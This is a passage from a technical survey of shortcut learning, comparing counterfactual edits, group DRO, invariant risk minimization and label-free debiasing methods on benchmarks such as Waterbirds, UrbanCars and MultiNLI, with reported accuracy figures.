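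A background swap keeps the object and replaces everything around it. Alavi used swaps both to measure a network's reliance on the background and to reduce it. Swapping the background changed 13.1% of the network's predictions after ordinary training on Waterbirds, but 1.5% after training on swapped images.

### Human rewrites of text

Text has no background layer to replace, so Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to rewrite negative film reviews as positive and positive ones as negative. The workers were told to keep each review coherent and make only necessary changes, and they produced 2,440 rewritten reviews. They earned 65 cents per rewrite, and the whole study, which also covered sentence pairs, cost $10,778.

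These rewrites are the reverse of a background swap, because they change the label and leave the shortcut alone. The word "horror", for example, is more common in negative reviews. When a worker makes a negative review of a horror film positive, "horror" usually stays in the text. If every review with label y gets a partner with label −y and the same shortcut s, the combined data have the distribution

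$$p'(s,y)=\tfrac12\big[p(s,y)+p(s,-y)\big]$$

The shortcut s has the same distribution under both labels, so it no longer predicts y. Nobody has to identify the shortcut, because the same is true of everything the workers leave unchanged.

A small text network trained on 1,707 original reviews was right on 79.3% of original test reviews but only 55.7% of rewritten ones. Training on both kinds raised these figures to about 82% and 92%. Part of that gain comes from having seen rewrites in training, so text from other sources is a better test. Kaushik and colleagues trained five kinds of model on either a mixture of originals and rewrites or the same number of originals alone, then tested them on Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and Twitter posts. The mixture did better in 14 of the 15 comparisons. For the language model BERT, it raised accuracy on Amazon reviews from 80.0% to 85.1% but lowered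 accuracy on original film reviews from 90.2% to 88.5%.

### Why rewrites can disappoint

Results have been worse for SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labelled like those in MultiNLI. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) found that adding rewritten pairs improved generalization no more than adding a similar number of ordinary pairs. Adding rewritten pairs could also make models less robust on challenge examples.

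Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, trace the problem to core features that the workers leave unchanged. In one pair, the first sentence describes two children eating a pizza and the second says the two children are eating something. A worker can turn this entailment into a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking", but changing "two" to "three" would also work. Since "two" appears in both versions, it looks as uninformative as a shortcut, and the model learns to ignore numbers. Joshi and He prove that a simple linear model can have a larger error with the edits than without them if the edits cover too small a part of the core features.

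They then trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on 700 SNLI pairs and 700 rewrites of a single type, and tested it on several types. The baseline had 1,400 unedited pairs. Accuracies in per cent were:

| Training data | Tested on replaced words | Tested on insertions | Tested on negations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited pairs | 75.2 | 74.9 | 69.3 |
| Replaced words | 79.7 | 68.6 | 66.0 |
| Insertions | 67.8 | 79.3 | 55.0 |
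| Replaced phrases | 77.1 | 76.4 | 66.8 |

Training on replaced words or on insertions helped with edits of the same type but hurt on the other two types in the table. However, training on insertions raised accuracy on deletions from 65.8% to 69.8%. Training on replaced phrases transferred better, probably because phrase replacement includes many of the changes made by other edits. Transfer was also better on BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions, where training on replaced words beat the baseline on every type of edit tested.

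Joshi and He kept the number of examples at 1,400 and found that accuracy on MultiNLI rose as they included more types of edit. However, collecting more rewrites did not add enough variety. Rewrites beat ordinary SNLI pairs only when there were fewer than about 2,000 examples. They also lost their advantage with a stronger model. BERT scored 60.2% with rewrites and 59.7% without, but RoBERTa scored 70.0% with them and 73.8% without.

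Workers' habits can also strengthen an existing shortcut. Adding "not" is an easy way to create a contradiction, so negation words predicted contradiction even better in the rewritten data than in the original. On MultiNLI pairs that contain a negation but no contradiction, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 55.7%. The rewrites also strengthened the link between shared words and entailment. Film reviews may have been less affected because workers usually have to change several phrases in a review, but often only one word in a sentence pair.

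### The Whac-a-Mole effect

Edits that reduce a model's reliance on one shortcut can increase its reliance on another. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) names this problem after the arcade game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up. The paper introduces UrbanCars to study it, a dataset of composite images in which a model classifies a car as urban (such as a sedan) or country (such as a truck). The two shortcuts are the background, such as an alley or a forest road, and an object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow.

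Each shortcut matches the car in 95% of the training images, independently of the other. Both match in 90.25% of the images, only one of them matches in 9.5%, and neither does in 0.25%. Li and colleagues report accuracy on the training mix and then the change in accuracy when the background, the object or both point to the wrong class:

| Method | Accuracy on training mix (%) | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
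|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.6 | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| CF+F Aug (edits) | 96.8 | −16.0 | +0.4 | −19.4 |
| CutMix | 96.6 | −45.0 | −4.8 | −86.5 |
| Subsampling by background | 92.6 | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| Subsampling by object | 93.1 | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
| Subsampling by both | 71.1 | −4.7 | −0.3 | −6.3 |

Subsampling by background eliminated the loss from misleading backgrounds but more than tripled the loss from misleading objects. Subsampling by object had the opposite effect. CF+F Aug, which edits the shortcut cues, eliminated the loss from objects but slightly increased the loss from backgrounds. CutMix, a general-purpose method that pastes part of one training image into another, tripled the loss from backgrounds.

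Using the labels of both shortcuts kept all the gaps small, but accuracy on the training mix fell to 71.1%. With 4,000 images per class, only 10 cars of each class have both a misleading background and a misleading object, so making the eight groups equal in size leaves 80 training images. Li and colleagues avoided this loss by editing images. They swapped both backgrounds and objects and trained a separate final layer for each type of edit. Accuracy on the training mix was 96.7%, and the largest gap was 5.9 points.

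Methods that guess the groups from a model's early mistakes have the further problem that their results can depend on when those mistakes are collected. The network learned the background in its first pass through the data and relied more on the object after its second. Just Train Twice therefore enlarged the object gap when it used mistakes from the first pass, and the background gap when it used mistakes from the second.

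Li and colleagues also found multiple shortcuts in ImageNet. Many training photographs of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters. When the researchers put a similar watermark on every test image, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. Edits that changed the images' texture or background slightly increased the watermark's effect on the carton class, from a gain of 30 points to 36. But the test set has only 50 cartons, so the difference is three images, and the evidence from UrbanCars is much stronger.

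### The additive margin rule

Alavi explains the effect by extending the two-cue model from the first section to any number of shortcuts. In this model, if edits randomize a shortcut in every training image, its weight drops to zero, while the core feature and the remaining shortcuts keep their weights.

Let λ(u) = log(u/(1 − u)) be the log-odds of a cue that is right with probability u. Let p be the reliability of the core feature, ρⱼ that of shortcut j, and U the set of uncovered shortcuts. For a group in which the core feature is right and the shortcuts in the set F point the wrong way, the margin is

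$$M(F)=\lambda(p)+\sum_{j\in U}a_j\,\lambda(\rho_j)$$

where aⱼ is −1 if shortcut j belongs to F and +1 if it does not. The model classifies the group correctly exactly when M(F) is positive. Suppose that the bird in a set of blurred photographs points to the right label 80% of the time, the background 95% and a watermark 90%. Their log-odds are 1.39, 2.94 and 2.20, which gives these margins:

| Edits randomize | Neither misleads | Background misleads | Watermark misleads | Both mislead |
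|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +6.53 | +0.64 | +2.13 | −3.76 |
| Background | +3.58 | +3.58 | −0.81 | −0.81 |
| Watermark | +4.33 | −1.56 | +4.33 | −1.56 |
| Both | +1.39 | +1.39 | +1.39 | +1.39 |

Before any edits, the model correctly classifies the group in which only the watermark is misleading, because the bird and the background together outweigh the watermark. Randomizing the background removes its support, so the margin falls from +2.13 to −0.81 and the model gets the group wrong. In general, covering a shortcut harms a group when the shortcut favored the correct label there and the group's margin was positive but no larger than the shortcut's log-odds.

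The lowest margin still improves, from −3.76 to −0.81. It belongs to the groups in which every uncovered shortcut misleads, and it equals the core feature's log-odds minus those of all the uncovered shortcuts. Covering one more shortcut removes one of the subtracted terms, so the lowest margin rises and worst-group accuracy cannot fall. Worst-group accuracy may not rise immediately, though, and in the example it stays at zero until edits cover both shortcuts.

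The examples don't need to break every shortcut if the core feature outweighs the ones that remain. If the watermark predicted the label correctly only 75% of the time, its log-odds would be 1.10, and randomizing only the background would be enough.

The rule assumes that every training image is edited. If only half are, a background that predicted the label correctly 95% of the time still does so about 72.5% of the time, and its log-odds fall only to about 0.97. As a result, the covered shortcuts in Alavi's simulations kept some influence, and only 35% of the predicted losses in single groups occurred.

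Alavi also tested the rule on a network that told cats from dogs in small images with four artificial shortcuts: a corner patch, a tint, a border and a faint grating. Ordinary training gave 99.2% accuracy on data like the training data and 0% on the worst group. Covering all four shortcuts raised worst-group accuracy to 70.9%, close to the roughly 73% achievable from the animals alone, but lowered accuracy on data like the training data to about 73%. As coverage grew, 97.6% of the significant changes in group accuracy were in the predicted direction.

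Accuracy fell by an average of 8.5 points on groups where only covered shortcuts misled, contrary to the prediction that it would stay the same. In some images the animal was hard to recognize, and the remaining shortcuts had pointed to the right answer. Learning to ignore some shortcuts did not teach the network to ignore others. In another test with eight shortcuts, covering four of them lowered average accuracy from 89.7% to 47.3% on groups where only the other four misled.

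### How many bad edits training can tolerate

An edit is bad if it changes the core feature but keeps the old label, for example by turning a waterbird into a landbird. If a share δ of the edits is bad, the core feature agrees with the label less often:

$$p_\delta=p(1-\delta)+(1-p)\delta$$

The core feature must still outweigh the uncovered shortcuts. If R is the sum of their log-odds and σ is the logistic function, which turns log-odds back into a probability, this requires

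$$\delta<\delta^*=\frac{p-\sigma(R)}{2p-1}$$

When the edits cover both shortcuts in the example, R is zero and the tolerance is 50%. When they cover only the background, there is no tolerance, because the watermark outweighs the bird. If the watermark were right only 75% of the time, the tolerance would be (0.80 − 0.75)/0.60, or 8.3%. Training can therefore withstand more bad edits when the edits cover more of the shortcuts.

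Unequal classes reduce the tolerance because the model starts out biased toward the common class. When every shortcut is covered and the core feature is nearly perfect, the tolerance roughly equals the share of the rarer class.

The danger is greatest when the uncovered shortcuts match the label in every training image and the model fits the data perfectly. A landbird on water labelled "waterbird" then teaches the model the wrong answer for real landbirds on water. In a simulation with 1,000 training examples, one bad edit reduced worst-group accuracy to zero after 873 training steps. A single correctly labelled example in which an uncovered shortcut does not match the label keeps the core feature's weight from falling all the way to zero. A strong enough penalty on large weights also helps.

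### Two shortcuts in real photographs

Alavi tested these results on a variant of Waterbirds in which the background matches the bird in 95% of the training images and a semi-transparent watermark matches it in 90%. After ordinary training, a ResNet-50 had a worst-group accuracy of 66.5%. This rose to 85.8% with edits to the watermark, 93.4% with edits to the background and 98.2% with edits to both.

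Covering the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading, and covering the watermark lowered it from 91.9% to 86.2% on images where only the background was misleading. These losses are much smaller than in the worked example because real birds are far more informative than a cue that is right 80% of the time.

Bad edits did more damage. With only the background covered, making 5% of the edits bad cut worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%, below the result of ordinary training. Covering both shortcuts made the model more tolerant of bad edits, as predicted. Alavi's original calculations put the tolerance at 10% with the background covered and 50% with both covered, but these were too high. Correcting for the rarer class's 21% share lowered them to 3% and 21%, which matched the results. This match is weaker evidence than a successful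 prediction because Alavi derived the correction after seeing that the first figures were wrong. The consistency penalty made bad edits more harmful. With both shortcuts covered and 10% of edits bad, worst-group accuracy was 85.9% with the penalty and 96.9% without it.

Alavi's full procedure, called PEEL, therefore checks edits before training on them. It measures how much each type of edit changes the model's output compared with harmless edits, such as small changes in colour. It then checks 50 examples of each type that has a significant effect, and discards the type if the 95% upper confidence bound on its share of bad edits is above 15%. It retrains the model and repeats the process until no new type of edit has a significant effect. Without the check, worst-group accuracy on the two-shortcut dataset was 85.6% instead of 98.2%.

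Measuring the change in output detects shortcuts more reliably than counting changed predictions. When there are eight redundant shortcuts, altering one rarely changes the prediction because the others outweigh it. A version of PEEL that counted changed predictions found no shortcuts in three of five runs, while the standard version found all eight every time.

### Exact and generated edits

All these results come from exact edits, which are possible only when someone can separate the shortcut from the rest of the image. For Waterbirds, Alavi used outlines of the birds and new photographs of the benchmark's four kinds of scenery. The edits came from a library of the benchmarks' own operations, so the edited training images were made in almost the same way as the test images. The results show what good edits can achieve, but not whether anyone can make such edits for ordinary photographs.

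In a more automatic version, a vision-language model describes images that the classifier finds hard and images that it classifies confidently. A language model turns the differences into suspected shortcuts, such as "waterfront scenes". The program then either selects an exact edit from the library or asks an image generator to make one. The table compares the worst-group accuracies in per cent with those of two methods that use group labels, GroupDRO (group DRO in the previous section) and Just Train Twice:

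| | Two-shortcut Waterbirds | Waterbirds | UrbanCars | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 66.5 | 74.1 | 20.0 | 44.8 |
| Exact edits, chosen by hand | 98.2 | 94.0 | 94.1 | – |
| Exact edits, chosen automatically | 98.0 | 93.5 | 94.1 | – |
| Generated edits | 78.9 | 80.0 | 72.0 | 42.8 |
| GroupDRO | 85.6 | 86.3 | 80.5 | 87.6 |
| Just Train Twice | 83.1 | 80.6 | 71.2 | 49.8 |

Choosing the edits automatically barely reduced accuracy, so the main weakness was the image generator. On Waterbirds, generated edits gained 6 points over ordinary training, compared with about 20 points for exact edits. Generated edits did better on Spawrious, a dataset of dog breeds in different locations that has no exact edits, raising worst-group accuracy from 55.1% to 73.2% on one version and from 34.1% to 46.5% on another.

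The generated edits rarely damaged the object, because the program protected it with a mask, but many of them did not change the shortcut. Across the three bird and car datasets, only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits changed the true background. These figures are lower bounds on how often the edits worked, because some edits were meant to do something else, such as add a sailboat. None of the generators tested could reliably add or remove a watermark.

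On CelebA, generated edits did not help. Hair colour and the signs of gender are close together in a photograph of a face, so it is hard to change one without affecting the other. In one of three runs, the check rejected the direct gender edit and kept only a "beard" edit and an irrelevant one about sports stadiums, and worst-group accuracy fell to 35.0%. In the other two, it rejected every edit, which left the original model unchanged.

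Automatic checks can fail too. When Alavi used an image editor without a protective mask, the editor redrew the object in at least 75% of the edits on the bird and car datasets, and the vision-language model accepted many of these altered images. In another experiment, a network learned to generate its own edits, and CLIP checked them. The network painted over the objects, and CLIP accepted 79% to 92% of the edits that altered an object. CLIP itself relies on shortcuts, and its worst-group accuracy on the two-shortcut dataset was 73.6%.

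Language models can now do the rewriting that Kaushik and colleagues paid people for. Alavi had a language model rewrite MultiNLI pairs under twelve instructions, such as adding a negation or changing names, while keeping the label. Alavi then tested BERT on HANS, whose sentence pairs share most of their words whether or not the first sentence entails the second. Accuracy rose from 59.0% to 64.7% when training used all twelve kinds of rewrite equally, and to 62.8% when the program chose rewrites based on the model's mistakes. On the half of HANS where shared words are misleading, accuracy was still only 31.7%. At most 2.1% of the accepted rewrites were pairs of this kind, so the training data still contained few examples in which the shortcut fails.

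## How can the training loss discourage a shortcut that stays in the data?

When neither rebalancing nor counterfactual editing is practical, a different training loss can discourage the model from using the shortcut. The four main ways to do this require different information: group labels, data from several known sources, marked regions of the input, or labels for the shortcut.

### Minimizing the worst group's loss

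Group DRO (short for distributionally robust optimization) replaces the average loss with the loss of whichever group the model handles worst:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{DRO}}=\arg\min_\theta\,\max_g\,L_g(\theta)$$

where L_g is the average loss in group g. Training only on the current worst group at each step can be unstable, so Sagawa and colleagues give every group a weight q_g and update the weights and the model in turn:

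$$q_g\leftarrow\frac{q_g\,e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_h q_h\,e^{\eta L_h}},\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta-\alpha\sum_g q_g\nabla L_g(\theta)$$

Here η and α are step sizes. If η is 0.01 and one group's loss stays 1 higher than another's, its weight relative to the other group's grows by a factor of 2.7 in 100 steps. The extra computation adds less than 5% to the training time.

The weights only matter while the groups have different losses. A large network can fit every training example, and then every group's loss is close to zero, so minimizing the worst loss is no different from minimizing the average. Sagawa and colleagues therefore tried two ways of keeping the network from fitting everything. One was to raise the L2 penalty from its usual 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA, and the other was to stop training early. Worst-group accuracies in per cent were:

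| | Waterbirds, ordinary | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ordinary | CelebA, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual settings | 60.0 | 76.9 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| Strong L2 penalty | 21.3 | 84.6 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| Early stopping | 6.7 | 86.0 | 25.0 | 88.3 |

Regularization made ordinary training worse on rare groups, because a model that can't fit every example gets the lowest average loss by misclassifying the rare ones. On MultiNLI, a stronger L2 penalty didn't help, but early stopping raised group DRO's worst-group accuracy from 66.4% to 77.7%.

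Small groups still generalize less well than large ones. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, accuracy in the smallest group was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images, compared with 1.0 point in the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues corrected for this by adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 to the loss for the group of 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 to the loss for the group of 3,498 landbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

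They also compared group DRO with sampling all groups equally often, tuning both. Group DRO scored higher on Waterbirds (91.4% vs. 88.0%), CelebA (88.9% vs. 83.3%) and MultiNLI (77.7% vs. 64.8%). Its lead on Waterbirds and CelebA may not hold, since Youbi Idrissi and colleagues found that simple balancing did about as well on those two datasets. If the loss is convex, some set of fixed group weights gives the same model as group DRO, but finding those weights is as hard as solving the original problem. For neural networks, such weights may not exist.

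Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, and it protects only against shortcuts that define the groups. It can also put too much weight on a group with many wrong labels, because that group's loss stays high whatever the model learns.

### One predictor for every environment

Sometimes nobody has labelled the shortcut, but people know where each example came from, such as which hospital took an X-ray. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) use this information, assuming that the data come from several environments and that the shortcut is more reliable in some than in others. For example, cows might stand on grass in 80% of the pictures from one country and 90% of those from another.

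Minimizing the worst environment's loss would not remove the shortcut here, because grass helps in both countries. What differs is how much weight it should get. Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate this with a number y that equals a core feature x₁ plus noise, and a shortcut x₂ that equals y plus noise of variance 1. The variance of x₁ and of the first noise term is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. The best linear predictions of y are then

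$$0.09\,x_1+0.91\,x_2\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.05\,x_1+0.95\,x_2$$

A predictor that uses only x₁ has a weight of exactly 1 in both environments. Forcing the features to have the same distribution in both would not single out x₁, because the variance of x₁ differs between them.

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) therefore looks for a representation Φ on which one classifier w is the best possible in every environment e:

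$$\min_{\Phi,w}\sum_e R_e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R_e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{for all } e$$

where R_e is the average loss in environment e. Each constraint is an optimization problem in its own right, so the practical version, IRMv1, uses a penalty instead:

$$\min_f\sum_e\left[R_e(f)+\lambda\left(\frac{d}{dw}R_e(w f)\Big|_{w=1}\right)^2\right]$$

The penalty measures whether multiplying all the model's outputs by a number slightly above or below 1 would reduce the loss in an environment. It is zero if no such rescaling would help in any environment.

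Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on coloured digits. Shape matched the label 75% of the time in every environment. Colour matched it 90% and 80% of the time in the two training environments, but only 10% of the time in the test environment. *ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reproduces test accuracies of 17.1% after ordinary training and 66.9% with IRM. A model that used only shape could reach 75%.

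A small change to this problem makes the practical version fail. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, let the shape match the label 90% of the time and the colour 80% and 75%, again with 10% in the test. They reduced each image to two binary features and compared the squared-error losses:

| | First training environment | Second training environment | Test |
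|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Exact IRM | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM with only a rescaling constraint | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

The reason is that a model can pass the rescaling test and still use the colour. In this problem, a model comes down to two numbers: the size of its output when shape and colour agree (a) and when they disagree (b), with the sign following the shape. For squared error, the penalty is zero in the two training environments when

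$$0.74a^2+0.26b^2=0.70a+0.10b$$
$$0.70a^2+0.30b^2=0.65a+0.15b$$

One solution is a = b = 0.8, which does not use the colour. Another is a = 0.956 and b = 0.294, which uses the colour and has a lower training loss, so the method returns it. Adding environments would not help, because the penalty for this second solution is zero however reliable the colour is, including at the 10% reliability in the test.

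*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) describes another failure. A model can match the best invariant predictor on nearly all the training data, which keeps its penalty tiny, but match the ordinary predictor everywhere else. When the test data lie far from every training environment, the model behaves like the ordinary predictor on nearly all of them. Kamath and colleagues add that sampling noise alone can make a truly invariant predictor look slightly suboptimal in each environment, so even the exact constraint can exclude it.

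### Penalizing marked regions of the input

If people can point to the shortcut in an image, neither groups nor environments are necessary. They draw a mask m that is 1 for pixels that should not matter and 0 for the rest. A method from 2017 called "right for the right reasons" then penalizes the model's sensitivity to the masked pixels:

$$\ell\big(f(x),y\big)+\lambda\,\big\lVert m\odot\nabla_x f(x)\big\rVert_2^2$$

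The gradient ∇ₓf measures how much the output changes when each pixel changes slightly, and ⊙ multiplies the gradient by the mask at each pixel. The original method also penalizes large parameters.

The weakness is that a gradient describes only very small changes. Suppose that a model's output jumps when a patch becomes brighter than some threshold. The gradient is zero for dark patches and for bright ones, so the penalty is zero too, even though the model depends on the patch. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, therefore penalize the largest gradient that occurs when the masked pixels change by up to ε:

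$$\ell\big(f(x),y\big)+\lambda\max_{\lVert\xi\rVert\le\varepsilon}\big\lVert m\odot\nabla_x f(x+m\odot\xi)\big\rVert_2$$

If this gradient never exceeds δ, then no change of size ε in the masked pixels can move the output by more than δε.

Computing the exact maximum is infeasible for large networks, so Ghitu and colleagues tried three approximations: testing random changes, searching for the worst change step by step, and calculating an upper bound. They tested them on digits with a grey patch in one corner, photographs of skin lesions, microscope images of plants, and film reviews. About half of the benign lesions have a coloured patch in the picture. In the reviews, every positive training example began with the word "spielberg" and every negative one with "jonah", while the test reviews contained one of the two words at random. Worst-group accuracies in per cent were:

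| | Digits | Skin lesions | Plants | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 22.4 | 51.7 | 52.5 | 0.1 |
| Original gradient penalty | 85.4 | 63.0 | 64.8 | 64.7 |
| Random changes | 88.9 | 78.2 | 66.5 | 74.0 |
| Step-by-step search | 89.5 | 66.7 | 79.2 | 83.0 |
| Upper bound | 94.7 | 71.5 | 82.3 | – |

Every version improved on the original penalty, but none was best in every case. Some results varied a lot between runs. On the plant data, the standard deviation was 21 points for the original penalty and 29 for random changes, compared with 1 for the upper bound.

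Ghitu and colleagues found that masking 20% of the training examples could be enough, and that the quality of the masks mattered more than their number. Masks that were too large did the most harm because they also covered core features, while masks that were too small did little. The method works only if the shortcut occupies its own region of the image, so it can't handle a tint over the whole image. They also acknowledge that masking only some of the shortcuts can lead to the Whac-a-Mole problem.

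### Making predictions independent of the shortcut

If the training examples have labels for the shortcut s, the loss can instead penalize a statistical link between s and the model's output. The penalty can compare the outputs for the two values of s across all examples, or separately for each label y:

$$D\big(P(f\mid s{=}{+}1),\,P(f\mid s{=}{-}1)\big)\qquad\text{or}\qquad\sum_y D\big(P(f\mid y,s{=}{+}1),\,P(f\mid y,s{=}{-}1)\big)$$

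where D measures the distance between two distributions.

Penalizing the overall difference in a model's outputs between backgrounds also penalizes a model that ignores the shortcut. In the Waterbirds training set, 85% of the birds on water are waterbirds, compared with 1.6% of those on land. A perfect classifier's outputs differ by the same amount between the two backgrounds, so the overall penalty would push it towards mistakes. If the penalty compared backgrounds within each label instead, it would be zero for this classifier.

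The opposite happens in the earlier medical example, where a diagnosis depends on a lesion and on the patient's age, and lesion and age are unrelated. The overall penalty is zero for a model that uses only the lesion. But among patients with the diagnosis, 83% of young patients and only 64% of old patients have the lesion, because old age can account for the diagnosis when there is no lesion. The penalty within each label would therefore discourage the model from using the lesion.

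Victor Veitch and colleagues call a model counterfactually invariant if its output stays the same when only the shortcut changes. They proved in 2021 that the kind of independence this requires depends on the direction of cause and effect. In Waterbirds the label causes the input, because the kind of bird determines what the photograph shows, so the model's output must be independent of the shortcut within each label. In other tasks the input causes the label, as when the text of a review leads readers to rate it as helpful. If the shortcut and the label in such a task are linked by a common cause, the output must be independent of the shortcut overall. If they are linked only because of how people selected the examples, the output must be independent of the shortcut within each label.

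Independence is necessary but not sufficient for counterfactual invariance. A model can satisfy it on average and still change its answer when someone edits the shortcut in a particular image. Similar penalties can act on the latent representation instead of the output (covered in a later section).

### Why the training data alone are not enough

All four approaches rely on information from people. Yong Lin and colleagues proved in 2022 that, without such information or some further assumption, no method can in general learn from pooled data which feature is stable.

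A version of the two-cue example shows why. Cue A is right 80% of the time and cue B 95%, with independent errors. The data come from two hospitals of equal size, and there are two possible accounts of how reliable the cues are in each:

| | Cue A, hospital 1 | Cue A, hospital 2 | Cue B, hospital 1 | Cue B, hospital 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First account | 80% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Second account | 70% | 90% | 95% | 95% |

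The two accounts predict exactly the same data when the hospitals are pooled. For instance, both cues are right in 76% of the examples under either account. But A is the stable cue in the first account and B in the second. An algorithm that receives only the pooled data has to produce the same model in both cases, so it can't be right in both. If someone recorded which hospital each example came from, the two accounts would be easy to tell apart.

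Methods that work without group labels therefore assume something about the shortcut, usually that it is the cue a network learns first or relies on most. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Let Samples Speak* that a rule such as "the simpler feature is the shortcut" fails on coloured digits if the task is to name the colour.

### Learning from a first model's mistakes

When Just Train Twice trains its second model, it gives a larger weight λ to the set E of examples that the first model got wrong:

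$$\min_\theta\;\sum_{i\notin E}\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)+\lambda\sum_{i\in E}\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)$$

If the first model read only the background in Waterbirds, it would misclassify 240 images, exactly the two minority groups. But if the background matched the bird in 99.9% of the images, it would make only about five mistakes. With a perfect match it would make none, and the second model would learn the same shortcut as the first. Training the first model for too long has a similar effect, because the model eventually fits the minority examples too.

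*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* notes that researchers usually use group-labelled validation data to choose when to stop training the first model. Its method avoids this choice by blurring the images after training has finished. Blurring changed the prediction for about 70% of the minority images in Waterbirds, but only 7.3% and 3.5% of the images in the two majority groups.

*ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) tested Just Train Twice without group labels and chose its settings by accuracy on the worst class. On CelebA, the method's worst-group accuracy was 40.6%, below the 45.6% of ordinary training and far below the 81.1% that papers usually report for the method. On Waterbirds, it still reached 86.7%. The lack of group labels may not explain the whole gap between 40.6% and 81.1% on CelebA, since the amount of training data also differed.

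### Recent alternatives

Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, also start from a weak model's mistakes but use them differently. Their method, InterpoLL, mixes the latent representation of each majority example with that of a random minority example from the same class:

$$z_i=(1-\lambda)\,f_{\text{enc}}(x_i)+\lambda\,f_{\text{enc}}(x_j),\qquad \lambda\sim\text{Uniform}(0,\,0.5)$$

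The label stays the same, but the shortcut predicts it less reliably. After training on MultiNLI, BERT's accuracy on HANS was 75.6% with InterpoLL, 72.5% with group DRO, 71.8% with Just Train Twice and 62.4% with ordinary training. Accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI pairs barely changed. The gain was smaller for T5-3B, a much larger language model, whose accuracy on HANS rose from 78.9% to 84.5%. InterpoLL needs no group labels for training.

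ShortcutProbe looks for the shortcut in the latent representation of a trained network. It takes examples of different classes that the network assigns to the same class, and searches for a few directions that are enough to produce that prediction. These directions should carry the shortcut, since the examples don't share a true class. The method then retrains the final layer to minimize

$$\lambda\,\frac{L_{\text{original}}}{L_{\text{shortcut}}}$$

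so that the layer predicts well from the full representation but badly from the shortcut directions alone. It uses no group labels, even for validation. On CheXpert, a dataset of chest X-rays grouped by race and gender, worst-group accuracy rose from 22.0% to 75.0%. However, Zheng and colleagues found that randomly chosen directions also helped there, so identifying the shortcut does not account for the whole gain.

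A strong shortcut moves minority examples towards the wrong class in the latent representation. NSF, the method in *Let Samples Speak*, therefore flags every example closer to another class's average than to its own. It then averages the flagged and unflagged parts of each class with equal weight to estimate where the class would be centred without the spurious correlation. Finally, it rescales the features to bring examples closer to these centres and retrains the classifier.

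In a simple model of the data, the core feature has size 1, and the shortcut has size B and matches the label with probability ρ. The method then separates the groups correctly if

$$(2\rho-1)\,B^2>1$$

B has to be at least 1.05 for a shortcut that matches the label 95% of the time, and at least 2.24 for one that matches 60% of the time. NSF may therefore miss weak shortcuts, as its developers acknowledge. It needs no group labels for training or validation. On CheXpert, it raised worst-group accuracy from 31.2% to 70.2%, compared with 74.5% for group DRO.

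ProME, from August 2026, combines guessed groups with IRM. Wang and colleagues measure how much closer each example's latent representation is to its own class's average than to the other's. They split the training data at the median and treat the two halves as environments. They apply the IRM penalty together with a penalty on differences in loss between the halves, and then retrain the final layer on validation data with group labels. Worst-group accuracies in per cent, taken from different papers, are:

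| | Group labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 74.9 | 46.9 | 55.6 |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 91.4 | 88.9 | 70.0 |
| Just Train Twice, usual figures | Validation | 86.7 | 81.1 | 69.3 |
| Just Train Twice, Zheng and colleagues | None | 86.7 | 40.6 | 68.3 |
| ShortcutProbe | None | 90.8 | 83.4 | 79.9 |
| NSF | None | 91.1 | 84.3 | 79.5 |
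| ProME | Validation, also to fit the final layer | 93.1 | 89.3 | 78.7 |

*Let Samples Speak* lists the usual results for Just Train Twice as obtained without validation labels, but Wang and colleagues classify the same results as dependent on those labels.

The Waterbirds results for ShortcutProbe and NSF are weaker evidence for the methods than they seem, because both methods learn from validation images in which each kind of bird appears equally often on land and water. Retraining the final layer on the same validation images as ShortcutProbe, with only class labels, reached 90.3%. On CelebA, where the validation set is not balanced in this way, such retraining reached only 72.2%, so ShortcutProbe's 83.4% is better evidence that the method works.

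Retraining the final layer also accounts for most of ProME's result. In a test on Waterbirds, the penalties raised worst-group accuracy from 73.0% to 78.9% before retraining. After retraining, it was 90.3% with the penalties and 90.7% without them.

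## Can a shortcut be fixed by changing only part of the network?

Most of a network's layers turn the input into a latent representation, and a final linear layer turns that representation into a prediction. Most of ProME's gain came from retraining this final layer. Other methods add a part that is present only during training, or give the network several final layers.

### A branch that absorbs the shortcut

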